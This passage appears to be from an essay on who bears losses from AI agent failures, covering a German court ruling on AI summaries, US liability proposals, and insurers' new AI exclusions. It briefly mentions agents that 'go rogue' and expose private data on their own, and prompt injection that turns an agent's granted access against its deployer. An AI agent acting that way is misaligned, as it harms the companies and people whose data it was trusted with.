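Most guarantee-based defenses don't prevent misleading summaries. In June 2026, a German court held Google liable for its AI search summaries and rejected the argument that users can check the answers themselves, according to *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026). The case didn't involve agents or an attack. But if other courts follow it, a deployer may not be able to pass the loss from a summary that an attacker has manipulated to users just by warning them that AI makes mistakes.

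Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that the White House prefers lawsuits to new safety rules, but that experts doubt existing law covers agents that act on their own. A bipartisan group of senators wants civil and criminal liability for both makers and users of advanced models, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. In December, Rossini (2026) still saw essential gaps, especially for model developers, in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*

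### Insurers begin to exclude AI

A deployer that is liable for an attack has less reason to accept the failed tasks a defense causes if an insurer will cover the loss. For years, ordinary business policies covered many AI losses because they didn't mention AI. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) describes how this is ending. In January 2026 Verisk, whose standard forms many US insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for general liability policies. One of them removes cover for injury and damage "arising out of" generative AI, which it defines broadly enough to include text and code.

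A deployer with this exclusion may have to pay the whole loss itself, so its s rises. This can affect its decisions only if it knows about the exclusion. Lucas (2026), in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI*, reports that exclusions are spreading and that most clients haven't checked their policies. The wording of the exclusions may also cause disputes. Saini (2026), in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*, reports a warning from the chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty".

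Cyber insurance, which covers hacking and its consequences, has changed less. Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) found that insurers were mostly clarifying how existing policies apply to AI. The hardest cases have no conventional attacker, such as when a company gives an agent access to its network and the agent exposes private data on its own. An insurer might therefore refuse to pay for this kind of overreach. It is less clear how an insurer would classify prompt injection, because there is an attacker but the agent uses access that the company deliberately gave it.

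Some insurers are also considering exclusions for failures that affect many customers at once. If thousands of companies use the same model, one new attack could produce thousands of claims in a week. Rules enforced outside the model could limit these losses even when the attack works on every copy of the model, so insurers have a reason to reward deployers who use such rules.

To set a fair discount, though, an insurer needs to know how much a defense reduces claims. Claims Journal reports that insurers have little claims data on AI losses and find them hard to price. A deployer that accepts more failed tasks for security may therefore pay the same premium as one that doesn't. Insurers could start collecting this data by asking, with every claim, which defenses the agent had and whether anyone had turned them off.
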